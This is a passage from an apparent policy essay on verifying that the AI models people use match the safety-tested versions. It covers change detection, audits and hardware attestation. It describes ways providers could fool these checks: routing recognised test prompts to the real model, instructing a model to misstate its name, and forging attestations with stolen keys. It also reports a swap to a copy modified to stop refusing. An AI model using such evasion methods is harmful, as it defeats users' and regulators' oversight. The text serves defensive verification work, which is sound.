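Developers publish many test results but rarely connect them to the versions people use. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5, for example, gives detailed results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers using the API can choose a dated snapshot such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the report doesn't say which snapshot produced the results.

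Anthropic came closest to showing that the model it tested was the one it released. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, it states that it tested the final released snapshot. However, some of the figures for dangerous abilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Those figures may be a sensible upper limit on the danger, but they don't describe the released model.

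The nine change logs cover launches and prices well, but only three or four of them (the paper gives both figures) describe changes in how an existing model behaves. None of the seven developers that run both an API and a chatbot discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses, so a researcher who tests a model through the API can't assume that the results apply to the chatbot.

The total scores are less informative than the individual answers. A developer gets one point for naming the snapshot it tested and one for publishing a machine-readable change log, although the first matters far more here. This equal weighting puts OpenAI above Anthropic. Meta's API was partly closed during the study, which may have lowered its score. Six of the seven hosts tie at three points out of four, so the totals don't show that only Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Abraham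 and Bucknall stress that a low score shows a lack of public evidence, not misconduct.

### One name, several models

DeepSeek kept the API name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases over 19 months. A hospital whose software used that name would have received each new model without changing anything. DeepSeek announced the updates in its release notes, but the results of a safety test of "deepseek-chat" would soon have applied to a model no longer in use.

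An update can change a model considerably without changing its design. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that another round of fine-tuning raised the scores of DeepSeek's small V4 Flash model above those of the larger V4 Pro on independent tests.

The same model name can also refer to different systems at different companies. Azure adds its own content filters to OpenAI's models by default. Together AI runs OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b at a low precision that it discloses, while Groq doesn't disclose the precision it uses. When Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, AWS Bedrock still planned to offer it for another 143 days.

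### Comparing two sets of answers

Outsiders can look for differences between the service's answers and the tested model's. One answer reveals little, because a chatbot rarely gives exactly the same reply twice. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore compares many answers from a service with many answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy of the model.

They measure how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which both have the same token. If each word is one token, "the cat sat down" and "the dog sat down" match at three positions out of four. The test then takes three averages over pairs of answers to the same prompt:

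- A is the average number of matches when both answers come from the trusted copy
- B is the average when both come from the service
- C is the average when one comes from each

The distance between the two sets is

D = A + B − 2C.

If the service runs the same model, a mixed pair should match about as often as any other, so D should be close to zero. Suppose A is 12, B is 14 and C is 9. Then D is 12 + 14 − (2 × 9) = 8. To check whether chance could explain this, the tester shuffles the answers into two new groups many times and recalculates D each time. If fewer than 1% of the shuffles give a D of 8 or more, the tester can conclude that the service differs from the trusted copy.

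Gao and colleagues' test typically had a 77% chance of detecting that someone had compressed a model or added a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written), using 25 prompts and about ten answers to each. In summer 2024, they tested 31 hosted versions of Meta's Llama models against the weights Meta had published. They found differences in 11, including all four of Perplexity's. Some differed from the original about as much as a different model would. Each test cost at most $1. All of Together AI's versions passed. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, but the team did not share the work with the company before publication.

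The test can't show why a model's answers differ from the original's. Perplexity's answers were less varied, which could come from a changed setting rather than different weights. One of the 11 was on Replicate, so even a host that gives each version a hash may not be serving the developer's original.

### Watching for changes

Outsiders can check a service that runs an open model such as Llama by comparing it with a downloaded copy. They have no trusted copy of a closed model such as GPT-5, so they can only compare the service with its own earlier behaviour. This can show that the model has changed since they started watching, but not whether it was the tested model at the start.

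This kind of monitoring has become very cheap. Some services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens with each reply. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a service the single letter "x" every hour, ask for one token back, and watch for a jump in the average probabilities. In laboratory tests, this method detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. It would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

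The researchers followed 189 endpoints (addresses that each serve a particular model) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of them, but most of the endpoints belonged to companies that mainly host such models. The researchers found no suspected changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked providers about some earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

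Only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter returned probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) present a later method that needs only the text in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They look for prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. The reply to such a prompt switches between the two tokens even with deliberate randomness turned off. A tiny change in the weights usually breaks the tie, so one of the two replies stops appearing.

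They used this to monitor 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. In one case, Together AI's change log confirmed that the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. The other seven may not have been model swaps, because new chips or software can also change the replies. The method doesn't work everywhere, since in a wider search the researchers found suitable prompts for only 78% of endpoints.

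Such monitoring could also help honest companies. The same paper cites faults in Anthropic's systems in 2025 that worsened Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified them. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

### Providers that try to hide a substitution

All of these tests are weaker against a provider that expects them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied several ways to cheat. When a provider used a compressed copy for only a fifth of its answers, the test by Gao and colleagues flagged it about as rarely as it flagged an honest provider. Standard exams didn't help much, because a compressed version of Llama 3 70B scored 77.8% on general knowledge, close to the original's 78.2%. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. Asking a model for its name is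 even less reliable, since the provider can give it hidden instructions to answer falsely.

Token probabilities provide stronger evidence, but providers can withhold them. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method available to users could reliably catch a provider determined to cheat, and that hardware attestation was the most robust alternative.

Unofficial resellers offer access to well-known models at a discount or in countries where the developer doesn't sell it, and some may secretly substitute a different model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 endpoints from three resellers, and 11 failed a check designed to identify the model from its answers. On a test of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own service but about 37% through each of the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that such checks are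 probabilistic and can't show that a reseller meant to deceive. They also found 187 academic papers whose code used services of this kind, so some published results about a named model may describe another one.

Resellers are easier to check than developers because testers can compare a reseller's service with the official one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a newer test, tried on 16 models, that can also estimate the share of requests a reseller sends to a substitute model. The test still needs a reference endpoint that the tester trusts.

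An auditor could save a closed model's answers to a set of secret prompts during the safety tests, then send the same prompts to the public service from accounts the developer doesn't recognise and compare the answers. This would be fairly cheap, and the saved answers would address the lack of a trusted copy of the model. But the method would work only while the prompts stayed secret, and it could still miss a substitute model used for a small share of requests.

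### Changed safeguards and rare behaviours

A model can lose its safeguards without losing its abilities. In November 2026, an intruder replaced the copy of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behind one of Prime Intellect's endpoints with a copy modified to stop refusing requests. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* reports that the substitute answered customers for about 53 hours. The modification did not affect the substitute's scores on two tests of ability, but it refused only 1 of 100 harmful prompts, while the original refused 98. On another set of 240, the original refused 198 and the substitute refused none.

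A customer who checked only the quality of the answers would not have noticed the change. A test sensitive to small changes in the weights might have detected it, but someone would still have had to send harmful prompts to find out what had changed.

Safeguards outside the model are even harder to monitor. If a developer turns off a separate filter for questions about weapons, the model's reply to the letter "x" stays the same. Routing rules can also go undetected if they apply only to certain subjects. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5 passes some sensitive requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to the Taiwanese news report *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (商傳媒, 2026). Anthropic tells the user when this happens, but a company that didn't could hide the switch from anyone who tested only harmless questions.

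A test with 250 replies has only about a 2.5% chance of including a dangerous answer that the model gives once in 10,000 replies. The update that introduced the behaviour may be easier to detect than the behaviour itself. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on computer code, their test could often detect the change from how the model continued Wikipedia articles. Outsiders might therefore learn that a model has changed but not that it has become dangerous.

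Business customers can reduce the risk by running their own tests. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that customers write down how a model must behave, test each new version for the risks in their own use, and block it if it fails. A hospital, for example, could check that a model still refuses to recommend drug doses. But customers can block an update only if the provider lets them stay on the old version, and they may not know when to test if the provider changes the model without telling them.

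### Contracts that discourage testing

Terms of service may bar some outsiders from running these tests. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it. Only Cohere's terms mention benchmarking explicitly. The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) restrict customers from using their services to build competing products, and a company might try to apply that restriction to comparative tests. Together AI, one of the hosts, also prohibits benchmarking.

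The figure of six out of nine therefore includes one clear restriction and five ambiguous ones. A ban on building competing products doesn't clearly prevent a university from testing a model's safety, though a cautious university lawyer might still advise against testing. Anthropic enforced such a clause in July 2025, when it cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, and news reports at the time named benchmarking among its concerns. But OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat an independent researcher.

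Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight. Testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. Protection from lawsuits is of little use if the company can close the tester's account, so the law would need to prevent that too. It should also allow testers to notify the provider after the test, because a provider that knows about a test in advance can make sure it serves the right model. A strict ban on commercial purposes could exclude the paid auditors that the new state laws rely on.

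### Three triggers for disclosure

Current rules, including California's SB 53, often require a new report after a "material" or "substantial" change but leave developers much discretion over which changes count. Abraham and Bucknall would replace this discretion with three triggers:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large change in test scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
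| Drift | A measurable shift in answers to a large, fixed set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the hidden instructions, filters, routing, tools or similar parts | Record the change publicly within a set time |

The component trigger is probably the most useful. It covers the filters and routing rules that outside tests tend to miss, and it doesn't require agreement on how much a model's behaviour must change before the change counts. Outsiders would also know when to run their own tests. But only the developer knows when it has changed a component, so outsiders would again have to trust the developer to report it. The trigger could also produce a long list of trivial changes, or reveal to attackers which filter a company has just repaired. The public record could limit that risk by giving only the date and type of each change and a commitment to the details.

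Outsiders could check the drift trigger themselves with methods like those of Chauvin and colleagues. But the most sensitive methods also react to new chips, so regulators would have to set the threshold high enough that harmless changes don't cross it. The capability trigger applies the most serious duty to the most serious changes. In a case like the one at Prime Intellect, the change in refusals would have set it off even though the test scores hadn't moved. But a developer has to test a model after each change to know whether it has set off the capability trigger, and frequent full tests would be expensive.

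The proposal gives no firm numbers for any threshold. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that developers could tune their models to behave consistently on the chosen prompts while changing on others. They suggest replacing the prompts regularly or letting trusted testers keep some secret. Even then, the triggers would determine only when a developer must publish an update. They would not prove that the updated report describes the system in use.

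### The minimum link

A developer could let outsiders trace an answer to its evaluation by taking three steps:

1. It lists everything that shapes the answers, including the weights, their precision, the hidden instructions, the filters and the routing rules. It prints a single commitment to this list in the safety report.
2. It returns the same value, with a digital signature, alongside every answer from both the API and the chatbot.
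3. It publishes a transparency log that shows when each version of the list was in use and which evaluation covers it.

None of this requires new technology, and the commitment keeps the contents secret. Hidden instructions often include details such as the date or the user's name, so the developer would commit to the template rather than the completed text. If the developer ran several versions at once, each would need its own log entry, and any version that nobody had evaluated would be marked as unevaluated.

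These steps would fix the problem in the GPT-5 report, where readers can't tell which snapshot the results describe. They would also leave a signed record that a court or regulator could use against a developer that lied. But a dishonest or careless developer could still attach the right value to answers from the wrong model.

Abraham and Bucknall's standard is slightly unclear about how much outsiders must be able to verify. They define tracing an answer to its evaluation as something an outsider does with public information, which an accurate list of versions would allow. Elsewhere they ask for a way to verify that the model in use is identical to the tested one, which a list can't provide.

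To meet the stricter standard, the developer would need either hardware attestation, as in the Attestable Audits design, or a mathematical proof. 商傳媒 reports a similar proposal from industry and legal experts, in which hardware would sign a statement for each answer, identifying the model, its weights, their precision and the hidden instructions. The statement would also have to cover filters and routing rules, because otherwise it could be accurate even if someone had turned off the model's safeguards.

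## Can the proofs be trusted when the developer controls the machines?

Chip makers designed protected hardware mainly for companies that rent computers from a cloud provider. A bank, for example, can use it to hide customer records from the provider's own software. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, the trend has been towards protections that barely slow the machine, even if they are weaker against physical attacks. This trade-off suits the bank, because the provider guards its buildings and would lose customers if its staff tampered with the machines.

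Someone checking a developer's claims about a model has a harder problem, because a developer that owns its data centre has a much better opportunity to forge the evidence than an intruder would. It employs the guards, and its engineers can spend as long as they like alone with a machine. A developer that rents its machines has less opportunity, unless the cloud company also wants the claim to look true.

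### What an attestation rests on

An attestation is only as reliable as the chip maker's keys. A developer with a stolen key could sign a statement that it is running the tested model while running a different one. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) concludes that attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it", because users now have to trust the chip maker.

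The chip maker can cancel a stolen key if it learns of the theft, but a developer that had extracted a key from its own machine would have no reason to report it. After researchers used a genuine Intel key to produce fake attestations, Intel updated its public lists of cancelled keys. A program that uses an old saved list would still accept the fakes.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* suggests that a government could also secretly order a chip maker to hand over the keys. Its author, who works at a company that relies on protected hardware, admits that this is partly speculation, since it assumes that Intel and AMD keep copies.

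Someone could alter a machine before it reaches the data centre. Researchers told SecurityWeek that an attacker might tamper with memory modules during manufacturing or shipping. AMD's *Why Device Provenance Matters* describes signed records that trace a chip from finished design to finished silicon. These records could expose a counterfeit processor, but they don't cover the memory installed beside it or anything that happens after the chip leaves the factory.

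Physical custody is the weakest point when the developer owns the machines. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attestation shows which code is running but not where. An attestation from a guarded data centre looks the same as one from a machine in the developer's laboratory.

Users also depend on the published software. The post on permissionless TEEs criticizes Google for signing the startup software for its ordinary protected machines without publishing the source code, which prevents outsiders from rebuilding it. Microsoft publishes the source of the equivalent layer in Azure, but outsiders can't confirm that the running copy was built from that source. The enclave's own low-level software can fail too. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes a flaw, disclosed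 in April 2026, that let a malicious cloud host forge AMD attestations without physically tampering with the machine.

Finally, users depend on the log's operator to show everyone the same version.

### The 2025 attacks and the chip makers' response

In 2025, researchers with physical access to the machines and less than $1,000 of equipment extracted attestation keys from current Intel and AMD server chips and thereby undermined attestation for Nvidia's GPUs as well, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*.

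These attacks weaken the evidence from the confidential tests described earlier. On the chips the researchers attacked, an operator with physical access could cheat without colluding with the chip maker, which Trask and colleagues had assumed would be necessary. Their trial with Gemini used the same family of Intel protections in Google's own cloud. There is no sign that Google cheated, but the hardware alone couldn't have ruled it out.

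Intel and AMD both replied that they don't promise to prevent such attacks. In an October 2025 notice, Intel (2025) said that its memory encryption gives limited secrecy against an attacker with physical access and doesn't protect against altered or replayed data. It added that it had published this limit in 2021 and would not issue a CVE, an entry in the standard public catalogue of security flaws. It also pointed to a setting on newer server chips that adds protection against one kind of physical attack. But Intel's later notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists those chip generations among those affected by the most recent research and leaves Intel's position unchanged.

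In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announced no plans for a fix. But its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes updates from December 2025 for a different physical attack that AMD also considered out of scope.

The chip makers' position is consistent, and reasonable for the bank. But a developer can't cite an Intel or AMD attestation as proof that its own engineers haven't tampered with the machines, because neither company claims that an attestation proves this.

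Updates can't repair the weakness behind the 2025 attacks. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that a fix requires changing the encryption hardware inside the processor, so servers already in use will probably stay vulnerable until their owners replace them. It also notes that an Intel enclave for consumer chips resisted such attacks. This suggests that the weakness comes from a design choice, which chip makers could change if enough customers wanted protection from the machine's owner.

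AMD may have started to address physical attacks. Its feature list for the new EPYC 9006 server chips includes "Physical & Side Channel Attack Mitigations", though AMD doesn't specify there which attacks. The first of these chips are in production, and servers using them were due in the last quarter of 2026, according to StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice* (2026). Intel's next server chip isn't due until 2027. ServeTheHome's *Intel Diamond Rapids the 2027 Intel Xeon at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) mentions memory encryption in the new design but not physical attacks.

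*Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026) sensibly proposes that anyone who promises physical resistance should state which attacks they tested, which they mitigated and which they ruled out of scope, a standard that AMD's one-line entry doesn't meet.

### Showing who holds the machines

Until better chips arrive, users can at least find out who has physical control of a machine. Intel advises them to do so, and its engineers have drafted a standard way to record the answer. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. A cloud company, a fleet manager or the owner signs the statement, rather than Intel. A program then checks that the statement and the attestation identify the same machine.

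The tool for producing these statements is unfinished. Its first release only extracts the machines' identities, according to Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's forum. The draft gives each statement a default lifetime of five years. If a cloud company sold a two-year-old server to an AI developer, the old statement could keep naming the cloud company for three more years unless someone cancelled it.

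Rezabek and colleagues go further and link the two kinds of evidence. In their design, the processor's attestation must match a second report from a security chip certified by the cloud company, to show that both come from the same physical machine. They built it for Intel machines on Google Cloud. They argue that the cloud company can be trusted because it would lose more in reputation and future business by tampering with its own servers than it could gain.

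That argument works fairly well for a developer that rents from an unrelated company. It fails if the developer owns the cloud, or if the cloud company has invested heavily in the developer. Even then, users would learn from an ownership statement that the machine's physical protection depends on the company they are checking.

### Apple's safeguards

Apple's service on Google Cloud has the most complete set of safeguards so far. Apple keeps a tamper-evident ledger of every Google machine in the service, which is meant to stop someone from slipping an altered machine into the supply chain. A server from an attacker's laboratory would not be on the list, even if it held a genuine chip. However, the ledger can't show that nobody has opened a listed machine since it was installed. Apple also doesn't specify in its announcement whether outsiders can read the ledger. If only Apple and Google can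 inspect it, users have to trust the companies that it is accurate.

Apple requires attestation from two independent suppliers for some components, so a thief with one supplier's key would still lack the other's. But the suppliers have to be independent in practice. In 2025, the failure of a processor's protections also undermined Nvidia's GPU attestation, which relied on them. Both suppliers' chips also sit in the same building, where a person with enough time could attack each in turn. If one of the chips is Google's Titan, its supplier is also the company that guards the machines.

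Apple's routing, which hides who sent each request, could also help auditors check a model. A developer that can't tell auditors from ordinary users can't give the auditors the tested model and everyone else a cheaper one, though the auditors would still need private test questions. The routing wouldn't stop a developer from cheating every user in the same way, because that doesn't require knowing who sent each request.

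Independent witnesses could make it much harder for a company to keep two versions of a log. Each witness is an outside organisation that remembers the last state of the log it saw, checks that the new one only adds entries, and signs it. Users' devices accept a log only if enough witnesses have signed it. Suppose there are ten witnesses and a device requires seven signatures. Two conflicting versions would need 14 signatures in total, so at least four witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness would never do. If the device required only five signatures, the company could show each version to a different group of five witnesses and get both signed, even if every witness was honest.

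Witnesses can also vouch for hardware, but this takes more work. A project also called Proof of Cloud sends people to confirm that particular machines are in a provider's possession. The post on permissionless TEEs is favorable to the project but acknowledges that checking every processor in person doesn't scale. At the time, outsiders also had no way to search the project's public registry.

### The audit behind Apple's certificates

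On Apple's original servers, Apple makes the chips, writes the software, owns the machines and runs the log. A phone sends a question only to a server with an Apple certificate, so users rely on Apple to issue certificates only to genuine, unaltered servers. The phone can't check that Apple does this, so Apple hired an auditor to check.

In June 2026, the accounting firm EY reported on how Apple had set up these servers over the previous year. Apple issues certificates in formal sessions that can cover thousands of servers at once. Members of three separate Apple teams must take part, and they use an automated toolkit that must pass a check before they start. Each server must pass five checks, including one that compares its software with the approved entries in the transparency log. The toolkit also confirms that nobody has issued certificates outside these sessions. Apple commits to tracking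 who has custody of each server throughout its life.

EY concluded that Apple's controls were effective and gave "reasonable assurance" that Apple met its commitments, which is the usual wording for an audit opinion. Requiring three teams makes it hard for one dishonest employee to certify an altered server, but it protects much less against a decision by Apple's leadership, because all three teams work for Apple.

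The opinion has large gaps. Some of the servers are in buildings run by Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, and EY did not examine those companies' guards, locks or cameras. Apple instead reviews the companies' own audit reports once a year. The opinion also leaves out Apple's AI services and covers a period that ended before Apple announced the move to Google Cloud. EY wrote the report for Apple, its enterprise customers and members of its security research programme. Other readers must accept that they "may not rely on" it.

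So a phone's cryptographic check depends on a certificate, the certificate depends on a procedure inside Apple, and outsiders' confidence in that procedure comes from an ordinary audit that partly depends on other audits. The check is still worth having because it reduces a broad question about Apple's honesty to a narrower one about how it issues certificates, which an accountant can examine. But an auditor is still needed, and most of the people whose queries Apple protects have no right to rely on this audit.

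### Hardware, proof and audit compared

| | Hardware attestation | Mathematical proof | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom users have to trust | The chip maker, whoever guards the machine, and the people who check the software and the log | The designers of the proof system and its software | The auditor, and usually the developer to show everything relevant |
| What could let a false claim pass | A stolen key or an altered machine | A flaw in the cryptography or in the checking program | Hidden evidence or a lenient auditor |
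| Does owning the machines help a developer cheat? | Yes | No | Yes, because it controls what the auditor sees |

Mathematical proofs suit cases where the developer controls the machines, because a false proof fails verification no matter whose machine produced it. However, a proof doesn't hide the user's question from the operator, and proving each answer takes many times as much computing as producing it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) therefore presents hardware attestation as an alternative that requires less computing.

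A developer could attest every answer and also prove a random sample of them. Someone with a stolen key could forge an attestation that users would accept, but the key wouldn't help them forge a proof.

A developer could also have a second company run the same model and compare the answers. According to the post on permissionless TEEs, adding operators weakens secrecy, because each extra company that holds the weights or sees the questions could leak them, but it improves accuracy, because only one honest company is needed to notice that the answers don't match. Apple mainly promises secrecy, so it has reason to keep the number of companies small. A developer that wants to show which model it runs could benefit from a second operator, if it trusted that operator with the weights and both machines did the arithmetic in exactly the same way.

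### Letting hostile experts try

Research on arms control for AI has to assume that the owner of the machines will cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) studied how rival states could check each other's large AI projects, and concluded that a state could probably evade hardware-based checks until researchers make substantial progress. It recommends six largely independent kinds of verification. One uses the chips' own security features, two use outside devices that monitor the chips' data traffic or power use, and three rely on people (whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work). A company has fewer resources than a state, so hardware-based checks might become effective against it sooner. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still classed attestation on AI chips as needing more research before regulators could depend on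 it.

The most direct remedy is hardware that resists tampering by its owner. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing AI chips in an enclosure that wipes their signing keys if anyone tries to open it. One obstacle is that AI chips produce a lot of heat, which the enclosure has to let out without creating a way in. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) found that nobody had yet tested such methods extensively on chips this powerful.

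Seals and cameras that only reveal tampering are easier, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated them highly feasible within one to five years. But someone has to inspect the seals, and random inspections, like random checks of a calculation, easily miss a rare fault. If a developer had altered one of its 10,000 servers to extract a key, inspectors who opened 300 at random would have a 3% chance of finding the altered server. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that a few compromised chips could be enough to break rules on how a developer deploys its models. For this purpose, an enclosure that destroys its own keys therefore seems much better than a seal.

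A fair trial would give several teams of experts the machines to keep, a stated budget and a fixed time, and offer a large reward for a false attestation that ordinary users' devices accept. The smart-card industry already has a scale for describing such attackers by their access, skill, knowledge and equipment. OpenPRoT's *Threat Model*, from an open project on secure chip software, uses it. The testers should have no stake in the product. *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026) describes how Intel and Google have worked together to strengthen Intel's protections, but both companies sell services that depend on those protections.

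If a team succeeded for less than a developer could save by cheating, users should treat attestations from developer-owned machines as little better than the developer's word. If well-funded teams repeatedly failed, users should trust such attestations much more, though only against attackers with similar resources. It is hard to prove mathematically that physical defences are secure, so each new generation of chips would need its own trial.

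## Will developers adopt built-in verification unless required to?

Apple, Google and Meta have built attestation into AI services for ordinary phone users, and all three did it to protect privacy. It is less clear whether developers will use the same tools to back their safety claims. Built-in verification costs money and exposes mistakes, so a developer needs a reason to adopt it.

### Three services built for privacy

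Apple's Private Cloud Compute came first, and the other two services follow a similar plan. Meta's service gives WhatsApp users AI help with private messages, such as summaries of unread ones. *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a Meta white paper last updated in October 2026, describes a system in which the phone sends nothing until the server has shown that its software appears in a public log. Cloudflare, an outside internet company, keeps this log, whereas Apple runs its own. However, the log is a signed list rather than a Merkle tree, so phones can't check its history themselves and have to trust Cloudflare's signature.

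Google's service, which handles tasks such as summarising recordings on Pixel phones (*Private AI Compute*), gave outsiders less to check when it started. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the company publishes hashes of the programs its servers run, but its own internal systems check each server and then issue it a secret key. The phone connects only to servers that hold such a key. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the underlying evidence in a later release.

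None of the three companies describes a link between a safety evaluation and the model that answers the user. NCC Group's outside review of Google's service covered its architecture, encryption, attestation and the relay that hides users' addresses, which are all privacy and security matters. Apple's five requirements are also limited to privacy and security.

Meta has come closest to connecting an AI system's answers to its evaluation, apparently without intending to. Its log includes hashes of the models and system prompts, although Meta keeps the models and prompts themselves private. The log also includes the thresholds for what Meta calls integrity checks, which are probably content filters. WhatsApp users can export a report with attestation details for every protected server that handled their data. Most of the information needed for the connection therefore already exists, but Meta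 would still have to test exactly those versions and publish their hashes in a safety report.

### Who can refuse?

Part of the explanation for this record seems to be that a phone can refuse to connect when a privacy check fails, while nobody in a comparable position refuses when a safety claim lacks proof. But this doesn't explain why the companies built the checks. Apple writes the software on both the phone and the server, and Meta writes WhatsApp, so each company decided what its users' devices would refuse.

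Meta had a commercial reason to build verification into WhatsApp's message summaries. WhatsApp promises that only the people in a conversation can read it, and summarising messages on ordinary servers would have weakened that promise. Proof of privacy let Meta offer the feature. Developers don't yet have the same reason to prove their safety evaluations, because doing so doesn't let them sell anything new.

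Meta's design provides a rough test of the explanation. The phone checks the first server, which then checks the servers that run the models, including whether each model is in the log. Requiring each model to have a published evaluation as well would be a small technical change, so the ability to refuse is not all that is missing. Meta probably hasn't added the rule because no one both wants it and can withhold something Meta needs.

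Regulators have the broadest power to insist on built-in verification, since they could forbid a developer to release a model without evidence that it is the tested one. Existing and proposed rules in several important jurisdictions require less. California's SB 53 doesn't require even a hash of the tested model. The June 2026 House draft would require audits by designated organisations, according to Mintz (2026). The EU's code of practice calls for developers to keep an internal register of every device and location that stores an unreleased model's weights, according to ASIS International. A developer could probably keep such a register without giving outsiders any signed evidence.

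A regulator could start by accepting attestation as one way to comply. Developers that provided it might face fewer inspections, which would give them a reason to adopt the technology before it became compulsory.

Government buyers could act sooner, because they can put a condition in a contract without a new law for the whole industry. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require an audit before buying AI services, with the strongest requirements in areas such as health and defence. The contract would specify the assurance level, the risks covered and the auditor's credentials. A public hospital could also have its own software check the server's attestation before sending a patient's record. If the server were running anything other than the audited version, the software would withhold the record, much as a phone can withhold data from a server it cannot verify.

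Procurement is limited because, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, not every developer sells to governments. A developer might also build a verified service for the hospital and leave everyone else on the ordinary one.

Insurers could charge more or refuse to pay claims when a customer uses an unaudited model. They could also write policies that cover only answers from audited versions, and ask for signed records when someone makes a claim. Businesses that want cheaper cover would then have a reason to prefer developers that supply those records.

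This depends on knowing who covers AI risks. Some insurers have begun to exclude harm from AI, while others sell policies specifically for it. Exclusions often need government approval, and large insurers may put off the decision. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on requests for exclusions, and to require explicit cover for AI risks from frontier developers that sell to them. Two contributors to their proposal work for the AI Underwriting Company, which has an interest in that advice.

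Insurance is also poorly suited to the largest dangers. Brundage and colleagues expect it to help mainly with the everyday risks of using AI, such as a wrong answer that costs a client money. Insurers have little experience with pricing catastrophes and might be unable to pay for one.

**Large customers** can demand proof if a developer needs their business enough. Apple's arrangement with Google suggests what such a customer can get. Apple kept complete control of the software that runs its service on Google's machines and obtained a record of every machine involved. But few customers have Apple's size or engineers, and Apple used its position to protect privacy. Customers also care most about harm to themselves. A bank might insist on knowing which model reads its contracts but have no commercial reason to ask whether the same model could help someone build a weapon.

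Customers and insurers have little influence over a model that a company uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues cite Safe Superintelligence as an example of a frontier developer that puts little emphasis on selling to businesses or even on releasing products. For models used only internally, pressure to adopt built-in verification would have to come from a regulator or another country.

### Paying for the methods

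Nobody can require developers to provide evidence that the available technology can't produce, so Brundage and colleagues want philanthropists, governments and AI companies to fund research on the two highest audit levels. Their list includes confidential tests of full-size models, proofs of training, and teams that try to forge attestations. It also includes how outsiders can detect changes to hidden instructions and filters, which few people have studied.

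They want the leading companies to run early trials at the same time. The trials would start with methods that need no new technology, such as heavily vetted inspectors, and then add newer methods under realistic conditions. The companies would publish their failures as well as their successes so that other developers and auditors could learn from them.

Funding for verification research has been small. Baker and colleagues found that most of the research problems in verifying AI agreements were receiving little or no work in early 2025. The main exceptions were secure hardware attached to AI chips, which received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, and related work, which was expected to receive a further $2 million to $10 million. The 2024 grants would pay for at most about four level 2 audits at the prices in the 2026 audit proposal.

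Companies have since paid for some of this work themselves. Google tested a commercial model in an enclave and Anthropic released FlashProve. As far as their accounts show, neither was legally required to do so. These projects are evidence that developers will fund research voluntarily, but weaker evidence that they will put the results into their main products, where every user would see a failed check.

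### Agreements between rivals

Countries that distrust each other have the strongest reason to reject a promise without proof. If the United States and China agreed to limit how they train AI, each could refuse to limit its own training until the other had shown that it was complying. The phone in Apple's service also demands proof before it acts, but a country would have much more at stake.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) estimates which agreements countries could verify. It deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, for example that states could train large models across many small data centres and would use AI for secret military work.

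| Agreement | Could states verify it in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Share AI chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Detect and respond to emergencies involving AI computation | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
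| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

The fourth row matters most for AI developers, because it covers both training models and running them. The proposed method has three steps:

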